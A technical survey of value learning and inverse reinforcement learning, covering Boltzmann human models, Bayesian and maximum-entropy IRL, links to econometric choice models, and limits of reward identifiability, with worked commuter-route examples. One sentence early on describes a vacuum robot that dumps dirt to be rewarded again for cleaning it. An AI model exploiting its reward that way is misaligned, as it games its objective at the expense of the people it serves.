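# Value learning under uncertainty: inferring human preferences from incomplete and noisy behaviour

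## The problem of inferring preferences from behaviour

Value learning tries to work out what people want from evidence such as their actions, their choices between options and the objectives they write down. Artificial intelligence researchers study it because a machine that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what that person wants. Economists had already worked on a closely related problem for decades, mostly to predict what shoppers and travellers would do. Both fields usually represent a person's wants with a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, with higher numbers for what the person prefers. Researchers cannot observe this function directly, so they have to infer preferences from behaviour, such as which turning a driver takes or which treatment a doctor chooses.

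### Writing, copying or inferring

The alternative to inferring preferences is for a designer to write the reward function by hand. This works for chess, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but it works badly for driving. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), pointed out that a driver has to trade off several goals, and that the exact trade-off may be hard to state. Good drivers constantly balance delay against following distance, but few could say how many seconds of delay an extra metre is worth. A reward function that looks sensible can also produce behaviour the designer didn't want. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot each time it cleans up dirt, the robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely.

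A second alternative is to skip preferences and copy the behaviour. In imitation learning, a machine learns which action people take in which situation, with the advantage that it need not assume the actions serve a goal. Copying may be enough if the machine will only meet situations like the recorded ones, but it can fail when circumstances change. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even a small change in how noisy the environment is can make a copied policy unusable, while the reward function behind it still applies. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged "ant". When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, the ant trained by imitation failed completely, whereas one that could retrain on a reward function learned from demonstrations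 (recorded sequences of expert actions) developed a new crawling gait.

Economists also infer preferences to predict how people would respond to policies that have not been tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data could not show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust summarise, estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide. Imitating past behaviour could not have produced this forecast, but the forecast is only as reliable as the preference estimates behind it.

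In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues at Google Maps used 110 million trips to fit a reward function for route choice with 360 million parameters. The function covers the trade-offs travellers make between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24%.

All methods for inferring preferences from behaviour combine three parts: a set of candidate reward functions, data, and a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their behaviour. The learner can only infer a reward function that is in the candidate set. Without a human model, it cannot use a person's actions as evidence of their preferences. The human model also affects accuracy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers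 improved their estimates of the reward by modelling how people fall short of the best choice.

### The formal setting

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of step-by-step choice. A state describes the situation at one moment. For a driver, it might be which junction the car has reached and how heavy the traffic is. An action is something the driver can do there, such as turn left. The MDP also includes the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, and a reward function, which might give minus one for every minute on the road. Finally, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 three steps away counts for γ³ now. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action.

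The value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted reward that the agent can expect afterwards:

value(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

The second term makes behaviour over time harder to interpret than a single purchase. A driver may hate narrow side streets and still turn into one because it leads to a fast road. The learner has to work out where an action leads before it can infer anything about what the driver likes.

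A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest value. Real people do not, and a learner that expected them to would discard the true reward function at the first slip. The most common remedy is a human model known as Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Dividing each of these quantities by their sum over all the available options gives the probability of each option. The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1. Only differences in value matter, so adding 5 to every option's value leaves the probabilities unchanged. Economists call the formula the multinomial logit and machine-learning researchers call it softmax. Rawat and Rust, like many economists,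 use β for the discount factor and describe the noise with a scale σ, which corresponds to 1/β here.

Bayes' rule then converts behaviour into beliefs about the reward function r:

P(r | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | r) × P(r)

P(r) is the prior, the probability that the learner assigns to r before seeing any evidence. P(behaviour | r) comes from the human model. The result is the posterior, the probability of each candidate reward function given the evidence.

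### A commuter with two routes

Suppose a commuter can drive to work by route A, which takes 10 minutes, or by route B, which takes 14 minutes and is scenic. One morning the commuter takes B. The learner has two hypotheses. Under S, the scenery is worth 6 minutes of driving to the commuter; under N, it is worth nothing. Let each minute of driving reduce value by one unit, and let β be 0.5.

| Hypothesis | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing B |
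|---|---|---|---|
| S | −10 | −14 + 6 = −8 | 0.73 |
| N | −10 | −14 | 0.12 |

The last column follows from the Boltzmann rule. Under S, route B is 2 units better, and exp(0.5 × 2) is about 2.72, so the chance of choosing B is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 0.73. Under N, route B is 4 units worse, and exp(0.5 × −4) is about 0.14, so the chance is 0.12. If the learner starts with even odds, the posterior for S after one trip along B is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 0.86. A second trip along B raises it to 0.97.

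Much of the learner's confidence after two trips came from its assumptions. If it had begun with only a 10% probability on S, it would be at 0.81 after the same two trips. The choice of β, which the learner also assumed, matters more. The first trip moves the posterior from 0.50 to just 0.54 if β is 0.05, which describes a commuter so erratic that choices reveal almost nothing, but to more than 0.999 if β is 2.

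The result also depends on which hypotheses the learner considers. A third hypothesis, under which the scenery is worth 20 minutes, would fit the two trips almost twice as well as S does, because it makes the commuter almost certain to choose route B. Trips along B can only show that the scenery is worth a lot. To set an upper limit on its value, the learner needs to see the commuter sometimes take route A.

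### Origins in economics and machine learning

Economists studied this problem first, and initially hoped to avoid anything like a reward function. Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference theory in 1938 to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's course notes). In this theory, a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Samuelson's weak axiom requires that the consumer never reveal the opposite preference. In 1950 Houthakker extended this requirement to rule out longer cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that an economist could see the consumer's choices at every possible set of prices. In 1967 Afriat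 dropped that assumption and proved exactly when a finite list of purchases is consistent with some utility function, the economists' counterpart of a reward function.

These consistency tests are strict. A commuter who takes B on Monday and A on Tuesday, with nothing else changed, fails them unless the two options are exactly tied. Daniel McFadden's random utility models can account for such a commuter. In these models, an option's value is the sum of a part the researcher can measure and a private shock that only the chooser knows, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, then the difference between two shocks follows a logistic curve. The chance of choosing B over A becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of B − value of A))), which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. The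 rule can therefore describe people who always choose what is best for them, as observed by a researcher who cannot measure everything that affects their choices.

McFadden tested the approach on the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) railway before it opened, and described the results in Access Magazine in 2002. The official forecast was that the railway would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, modelled their choices and forecast 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden added that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. The errors in the inferred preferences had evidently cancelled out in the total, so a model can predict well even when the preferences inferred from it are wrong.

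In 1987 John Rust extended McFadden's models from single choices to sequences of choices, where people look ahead. About a decade later, Russell (1998) posed a similar problem in machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines IRL as finding the reward function from an agent's behaviour over time and a model of its environment. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and produces behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell supplied the first algorithms two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to teach machines skilled behaviour and to discover what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They found that many reward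 functions typically fit any given behaviour, so they used heuristics to pick one. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead kept all the candidates and gave each a probability, as in the commuter example.

The two traditions share a model. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that Rust's chooser, who is subject to private Gumbel shocks, and the chooser in a popular version of IRL, who gets a bonus for keeping behaviour random, follow the same softmax rule and produce identical data. But the two interpretations call for different responses from a machine. If the commuter takes route A one morning because of a private shock, such as an early meeting, then A was the right route that day. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the same choice is an error, and a helpful machine might have suggested B. *Learning Sequential Mobility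 Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, notes more generally that two methods can generate the same policy while attaching different meanings to the reward and the shocks.

### Four sources of uncertainty

A learner can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still infer the wrong preferences, or be unable to settle on a single answer. This can happen for four separate reasons, which need different remedies.

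Noise is the most tractable problem because more data corrects for it. People's choices vary from day to day, so any one trip may mislead. If the commuter takes A on the third morning, the posterior for S drops from 0.97 to 0.92. But after ten trips, seven along B and three along A, the odds in favour of S are about 9,300 to 1.

More of the same data does not remove ambiguity. If the commuter is indifferent to scenery but dislikes a junction on route A as much as 6 extra minutes of driving, the chance of choosing B is again 0.73, so no number of ordinary mornings can distinguish this hypothesis from S. A morning too dark for a view might. A more fundamental ambiguity is that a stronger preference and a less reliable chooser can offset each other exactly. If the scenery is worth 8 minutes and β is 0.25, the chance of choosing B is still 0.73.

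Systematic error is worse, because extra data can make the learner more confident of something false. A commuter who doesn't care about scenery but wrongly believes that A takes 16 minutes will also choose B 73% of the time, and a learner that assumes the commuter's beliefs are correct will become increasingly confident of S. In a real example from McFadden, drivers respond more to parking charges than to the depreciation of their cars, though both cost them money. Rawat and Rust concede that the standard assumption of rationality is doubtful, because people are evidently not perfect optimisers if a chess program beats every human player. They find relatively little work on how to infer the rewards of imperfect optimisers.

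Missing data can mislead the learner even when the commuter makes no mistake. Suppose roadworks closed route A on the first two mornings and the learner did not know. It would still assign S a probability of 0.97, mistaking the closure for a love of scenery. But with A closed, the commuter had to take B under either hypothesis, so the correct posterior is the 0.50 the learner started with. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns more generally that when a model omits part of the situation, the learned reward can include people's constraints and beliefs.

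## Inferring a reward function from demonstrations

In the commuter example, the learner compared a few hypotheses about a single decision. A practical algorithm has to search among infinitely many reward functions and account for long sequences of decisions. The classic algorithms start from similar inputs, namely demonstrations and an MDP that lacks only its reward function, so the learner knows where each action leads. They differ in how they choose among the reward functions that fit the demonstrations and how they treat the demonstrator's mistakes.

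### Maximum margin and feature matching

The method that Ng and Russell published in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes a demonstrator who never errs. In its simplest form, the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy and the reward depends only on the state. Every action available in a state then brings the same immediate reward, so the observed action can only be the best one if it leads to the best future. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition that must hold in every state:

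expected value of the next state after the observed action ≥ expected value of the next state after any other action

The value of a state under a known policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so these inequalities are linear and a standard linear program can solve them. A reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, because it makes every policy optimal. To select a single reward function, Ng and Russell choose the one with the largest margin, which is the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, summed over the states. Doubling every reward would double the margin, so they also cap the size of the rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) also describe a penalty on the total size of the rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero.

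The method works poorly when behaviour is inconsistent. If a commuter sometimes takes route A and sometimes route B, both choices can be optimal only if the routes are equally good, and then the margin is zero. Later margin methods tolerate some violations, but Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these methods still have trouble when no reward function makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

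Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the true reward function and aimed only to perform as well as the demonstrator. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from the car in front, with unknown weights w. A policy's total reward is then w · μ, where μ lists the discounted amount of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. If the learner matches the demonstrator's μ, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are. The algorithm works in a loop:

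1. Estimate the demonstrator's μ from the demonstrations, and compute μ for an arbitrary starting policy.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
4. Stop when the margin is close to zero; otherwise return to step 2.

Some mixture of the collected policies then performs almost as well as the demonstrator. For a commuter who takes B on seven mornings out of ten, the mixture is a random choice between always taking A and always taking B. Ziebart and colleagues objected that many mixtures can match the same features, and that Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing one.

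### A posterior over reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir doubted that demonstrations usually contain enough information to identify a single reward function. In one four-state example, a high reward at any one of three states would explain the agent's behaviour. Their Bayesian IRL takes observed state-action pairs, the MDP, a value for β and a prior. The prior can encode a guess about the task. One that peaks at zero suits an environment where most states are neutral, and one with peaks at both extremes suits a task with a few goal states. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, as it did to the commuter's trips.

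No formula gives this posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random list of rewards, one for each state, and repeatedly proposes a small change. If the change makes the list more probable, the algorithm accepts it. If the new list is only a third as probable, the algorithm accepts it a third of the time. Over a long run, it visits each region of reward functions in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Each step uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the algorithm never has to compute the constant that makes all the probabilities sum to 1.

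The output is a large sample of reward functions, which the learner can average. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the average reward function also has the smallest expected loss across the posterior. They tested the method on random environments of 10 to 1,000 states with two kinds of imperfect simulated agent. Its reward estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. They also showed that when the demonstrator is perfect and the learner knows its full policy, Ng and Russell's answer is the peak of the posterior under a particular prior that favours rewards near zero.

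### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues kept the requirement that average features match, but applied it to a probability distribution over whole paths. Among the distributions that satisfy it, they chose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This choice adds no preference for any path beyond what the features require. If actions have predictable results, the distribution is:

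P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) counts the features along the path, θ holds the reward weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and θ absorbs the coefficient β. The learner looks for the θ that makes the demonstrated paths most probable, by climbing the gradient of their log-probability:

gradient = observed average feature counts − feature counts expected under θ

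Suppose the commuter takes route B on seven mornings and route A on three. Each route has two features, driving time in minutes and scenery, with values (10, 0) for A and (14, 1) for B. The learner starts with θ = (−0.5, 0), so each minute lowers the reward by half a unit and scenery has no effect. A then scores −5 and B scores −7, which gives B a predicted probability of 0.12.

| | Minutes | Scenery |
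|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 12.80 | 0.70 |
| Expected under θ | 10.48 | 0.12 |
| Gradient | 2.32 | 0.58 |
| New θ, with a step size of 0.1 | −0.27 | 0.06 |

One step raises the chance of B to 0.27. If the learner repeats the step until the gradient vanishes, it reproduces the 70% exactly, but it ends with a weight of about +0.17 on each feature, as if the commuter enjoyed long drives. Choices between two routes determine only the difference between their total rewards, and the gradient assigns most of that difference to B's four extra minutes. If the learner instead fixes the weight on each minute at −0.5, the same trips imply that the scenery is worth 2.85 units of reward, or 5.7 minutes of driving.

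A road network has too many paths to list, so the algorithm computes the expected counts in two passes. A backward pass starts at the destination and sums exp(reward) over all paths from each junction to the destination, which gives the probability of each turn. A forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each road.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They used 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of left turns, and tested the model on 7,403 trips not used in the fitting.

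| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action Boltzmann model, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the distance driven, though Rawat and Rust describe this as predicting nearly 80% of paths correctly. It came close to the driver's whole route on only about half of the trips.

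The 2008 derivation is only approximate when actions have random results. It counts the environment's randomness as well as the policy's, which biases the model towards risk-taking, as Rawat and Rust explain. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues corrected this with maximum causal entropy IRL, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL.

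### The same model in econometrics

The corrected version is the form of IRL that matches Rust's model from econometrics. In both, the value of a state is a smoothed maximum over the available actions:

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × value(s, a))

value(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

Machine-learning researchers call this pair the soft Bellman equation. As β grows, V approaches the value of the best action. Kang derives the equation in two ways. In IRL, V is the most the agent can earn from its rewards and the entropy bonus combined. In econometrics, V is the expected total from the best action once the chooser has seen the private, mean-zero Gumbel shocks. Suppose two actions are each worth 0 and β is 1. The IRL agent does best by choosing each with equal probability, which gives an entropy bonus of log 2, so V is 0.69. In the econometric version, V is the average of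 the larger of two independent Gumbel shocks, which is also 0.69.

The estimation methods also match. Rust's procedure from the 1980s has an inner loop that solves the soft Bellman equation for trial parameters, and an outer loop that adjusts the parameters to make the observed choices more probable. Rawat and Rust show that when rewards are linear in the features, the gradient of this probability is again the observed feature counts minus the expected ones.

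Bayesian IRL uses the ordinary Bellman equation instead, so it assumes a demonstrator who may make a mistake now but expects to choose perfectly afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths, two of which share their first road. The action-by-action model splits its probability evenly at the first junction, so the two paths that share a road get 25% each and the third gets 50%. Under the soft equation, the shared road is worth log 2 more because it leads to two good options, and each path gets a third. But if the two paths differ by only one side street, drivers may think of them as a single route, in which case the action-by-action model's even split would be closer to the truth.

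### Why single estimates scaled better than posteriors

Apart from Ng and Russell's linear program, the methods described so far have to solve a planning problem to work out how an agent would behave under each candidate reward function. A gradient method does this once per step towards a single answer. A sampler has to do it for a large number of reward functions, most of them only slightly different. PolicyWalk saves work by adjusting the previous solution, and Ramachandran and Amir proved that under certain conditions the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of states, though that square is 4 × 10¹⁶ for a network of 200 million road segments.

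Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the Bayesian model but used a gradient method to find the peak of the posterior. They showed that most earlier IRL algorithms are equivalent to finding this peak under different priors and likelihoods. Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed to estimate the full posterior. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) approximated it with a simpler distribution. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, which samples the values of actions and calculates the rewards from them, because this takes much less computation than planning.

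A single estimate of the reward function doesn't show how much uncertainty remains. Suppose the posterior puts half its probability on the commuter loving scenery and half on the commuter hating a junction on route A. The peak will match one of these explanations, and a learner that keeps only the peak has no record that the other was about as likely. By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, a machine that only maximises expected reward needs just the posterior average, though the peak may be far from that average. A machine that should avoid serious mistakes, or decide when to ask a question, also needs the spread of the posterior.

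### Route preferences in Google Maps

Single estimates of the reward function made learning possible at a much larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) fits 360 million parameters to 110 million trips by splitting the world into regions and training a separate reward model for each in parallel. Within a region, the algorithm models the driver's next few choices with the computationally demanding soft equation, then assumes the driver takes the best route, which an ordinary shortest-path search finds quickly. With no soft steps, the algorithm reduces to a maximum-margin method; with one, to the likelihood from Bayesian IRL; and with unlimited steps, to maximum entropy.

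The team learned a reward function instead of a policy because a policy has to change with each destination, while a reward for each road segment can be stored in a database and used for any trip.

The headline gain of 16 to 24% in route quality is an increase in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 43% with Google's hand-tuned baseline to 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The 24.1% gain was for two-wheelers, which the worldwide comparison did not cover.

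The choice of reward model affected the match rate far more than the choice among the probabilistic algorithms. On a smaller set of cities, the Bayesian likelihood, maximum entropy and the new algorithm all matched between 49.9% and 50.3% of drives with the largest reward model, and about 45% with a simple linear reward.

An exact match is also an imperfect measure of what travellers want. The travellers in the data were using the app's navigation during their trips, so some presumably took a route because the app suggested it.

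### Cheaper estimates and faster rates

Recent work has reduced the computation needed for estimation, partly by reviving an idea from econometrics. In 1993 Hotz and Miller showed that a researcher can estimate choice probabilities directly from the data and avoid solving the planning problem again for every trial set of parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this approach. The learner first trains an ordinary classifier to predict which action people take in each state. The logarithm of the predicted probability is one of many reward functions that reproduce the behaviour perfectly. To select another, the researcher chooses a normalisation, for example that doing nothing always has zero reward, and the learner solves one linear equation by regression. The normalisation affects the inferred reward but not the ranking of policies,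 as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that removes Rust's inner loop and runs up to a thousand times faster.

Theorists have also improved the guarantees on how many demonstrations a learner needs. Earlier bounds on the error in imitating the demonstrator shrank with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so a tenfold improvement took a hundred times as much data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when rewards are linear in the features, the gap between the learner's distribution over paths and the best the model can achieve shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so ten times the data is enough. The squared error in the reward weights shrinks at the same rate, and the paper proves that no method can do much better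 when the model is correct and actions have predictable results. This error measure largely discounts combinations of features that barely affect behaviour, so the learner may not recover preferences that the demonstrations hardly reveal. If the human model is wrong, the learner converges at the same rate, but to the incorrect reward that best fits the demonstrations.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, restore some of the information about uncertainty that single estimates discard. They derive confidence intervals for quantities that depend on an inferred reward, such as how well off a person would be if some options disappeared, while allowing flexible machine-learning models for the behaviour and the environment. The intervals cover error from limited data. They take for granted that people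 follow the softmax rule and, where a quantity depends on the normalisation, that the researcher chose the right one.

### Reward functions written as code

A reward function with millions of parameters is hard for a person to check. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write the reward function as a short Python program. From expert demonstrations, the language model writes several candidate programs that each take a state and return a number. The system scores the candidates by how well they give high numbers to the expert's states and low numbers to states from other behaviour, such as random actions. It then gives the language model the states that a candidate scored wrongly, asks for a revision, keeps the best programs and repeats the process. In some experiments, it also trained an agent on the best program and added the agent's behaviour to the non-expert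 examples, which can expose a program that rewards the wrong thing.

GRACE inferred a multi-task reward for BabyAI, a set of simulated maze tasks, from 8 expert demonstrations per task. An agent trained on this reward succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the true reward. The comparison method, GAIL, trains a neural network to distinguish expert behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner for behaviour the network classifies as expert. It reached 31% with 2,000 demonstrations per task. GRACE did worse on one newly invented task, opening a matching door, where its agent succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the agent trained on the true reward.

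GRACE has trouble with states that consist of long lists of numbers. On a simulated humanoid body, GAIL with 200 demonstrations scored 6,521 and GRACE scored at most 5,921. GRACE was using GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B, though, which are well behind the language models of late 2026. The BabyAI demonstrations came from a program that solves the mazes optimally, so those results do not show how well GRACE would infer a reward from people, who make mistakes.

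## What stays ambiguous when the demonstrator is rational

Even with unlimited demonstrations and a correct human model, a learner cannot fully determine a reward function. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose move from A to B could mean that it likes B or that it dislikes A. A reward function's identifiability is the extent to which perfect data would determine it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several common kinds of data, including demonstrations, identify the reward only partially. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then works out what remains ambiguous under each of the standard human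 models, and when that ambiguity matters.

### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

Skalse and Abate let the reward r(s, a, s′) depend on the state s′ that an action leads to. They prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of scaling, potential shaping and redistribution.

Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A factor above one makes a Boltzmann-rational person's choices more consistent, but a learner can attribute this to scaling only if β is known.

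Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for every step:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The agent gains γ times a state's potential on entering it and loses the full potential on leaving one step later, but the extra step of discounting multiplies that loss by γ, so the two amounts are equal.

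Redistribution moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average. If a turn leads to a clear road or a traffic jam with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both cases is equivalent to 3 for the clear road and −1 for the jam. Rewards for outcomes that never happen can change by any amount.

### What perfect data settles

Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour with a known β fixes the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. The same is true of the maximum causal entropy model, where the soft Bellman equation shows why. With β = 1, the logarithm of an action's probability equals the action's value minus the value V of the state. Rearranging gives the average reward for each action:

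r(s, a) = log P(a in s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

Any choice of V gives a reward function that reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so one number per state remains free. In a maze with 49 positions and five actions, the reward function has 245 numbers, and knowing the behaviour perfectly still leaves 49 degrees of freedom.

A demonstrator who always acts optimally reveals less about their preferences than one who sometimes makes mistakes. A commuter who takes the best of three routes every morning never shows which of the others is second best, or by how much. The learner can assign any value to each state and any penalty to the actions the commuter avoids, and still fit the behaviour. It can therefore infer which policies are best but not, in general, how the rest compare. If two routes are equally good and the commuter only ever uses one, the learner cannot even tell that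 the other is as good. Under the Boltzmann model, worse mistakes are rarer, so the frequency of each mistake helps the learner infer how bad it is.

This ambiguity matters little if the machine acts in the environment where it learned. The reward function inferred from Boltzmann-rational behaviour ranks every policy correctly there, so a machine that optimises it does as well as one that has the true reward function. The machine can also learn to act optimally from an optimal demonstrator who uses all the best actions. Both guarantees require a correct model of the human, an assumption dropped in later sections.

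### Why the inferred reward can fail elsewhere

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 is in state A. It can take a reward of 1 now, or wait and collect 1.5 in state B, and the task ends after either reward. If we shape the reward with a potential of 2 for B and 0 for every other state, the reward for waiting rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the reward for collecting in B falls by 2.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
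|---|---|---|
| Take in A | 1 | 1 |
| Wait in A | 0 | 1 |
| Collect in B | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Value of waiting at γ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Value of waiting at γ = 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.55 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, waiting is worth 0.75 under both reward functions, so taking 1 now is better. No amount of behaviour can distinguish them. But if a machine uses a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is better under the true reward function, while taking 1 now is still better under the shaped one.

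Two reward functions can give an action the same average reward but distribute it differently among the possible outcomes, so they may disagree when the transition probabilities change. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 1 for any of the three rightward moves and −1 for any leftward move. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves as intended, the second reward function gives −1 for going right and 1 for going left, so the agent should go left instead of right.

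To measure such differences, Skalse and Abate first convert each reward function to a standard form that removes shaping and redistribution. They then rescale it to length 1 and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means two reward functions rank policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities change at all, even for one action in one state, the reward functions that fit any given behaviour include pairs as far apart as this measure allows. The same holds if the discount factor changes at all, provided actions affect what happens next. If one member of such a pair is the true reward function, the learner may infer the other.

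These are worst cases, and small changes cause a reversal only with extreme reward functions. If the discount factor in the example rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, the agent should still take 1 now, because waiting is worth 0.765. A potential of −24 for B makes waiting look better, at 1.005, but the shaped reward is then −12 for waiting and 25.5 for collecting. A prior that favours modest rewards would make this function very improbable. Skalse and Abate accept that if the true reward function is probably simple or sparse, and the learner favours such functions, the inferred function may well be close to the true one. Their results for a new discount factor don't apply if the learner knows that only one transition carries a reward, because no two such functions differ by shaping. Restrictions like these help only if they are true of the person.

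Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who has seen an agent act in one environment can only partly predict its choices in another. This is true even when the observer can see the utility the agent receives, because the agent's beliefs about cause and effect are unknown.

### Keeping every candidate or choosing one

A learner can avoid choosing the wrong reward function by keeping every one that is compatible with the demonstrator's behaviour. Metelli and colleagues, in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), estimate this set, called the feasible reward set. They measure error by the largest distance from a member of either the estimated or the true set to the nearest member of the other, which counts both missing candidates and spurious ones. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025),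 their algorithm needs about as little data as any method could when the learner can sample any state and action at will. With only a fixed set of recordings, a learner can at best estimate a smaller set inside the feasible set and a larger one that contains it.

In the example, the feasible set contains both the true and the shaped reward functions, so a machine with a discount factor of 0.9 could detect that they imply different choices about waiting. A Bayesian learner also keeps both candidates, but because they predict identical demonstrations, their relative probabilities stay as the prior set them, however many demonstrations it observes.

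Choosing a single reward function requires an added assumption. Adversarial IRL, one of the methods that Shehab and colleagues review, often selects a reward that depends only on the state. Shaping usually makes the reward depend on the next state as well, so this restriction excludes most shaped versions. It would also exclude the true reward function in the example, which assigns different rewards to taking and waiting in the same state.

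Economists often use a normalisation instead, such as fixing the reward of one anchor action in each state, which Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). This supplies the one number per state that behaviour leaves open, but a wrong anchor can produce wrong predictions. Suppose the agent enjoys waiting, so it gets a reward of 0.5 for waiting and then only 0.5 for collecting in B. At a discount factor of 0.5, the total value of waiting is again 0.75. A researcher who knows that the reward for taking is 1, but assumes that the reward for waiting is 0, will infer a reward of 1.5 for collecting. At a discount factor of 0.9, the researcher will predict that the agent waits, for a total value of 1.35. The true value of waiting is 0.95, so the agent should take 1 now.

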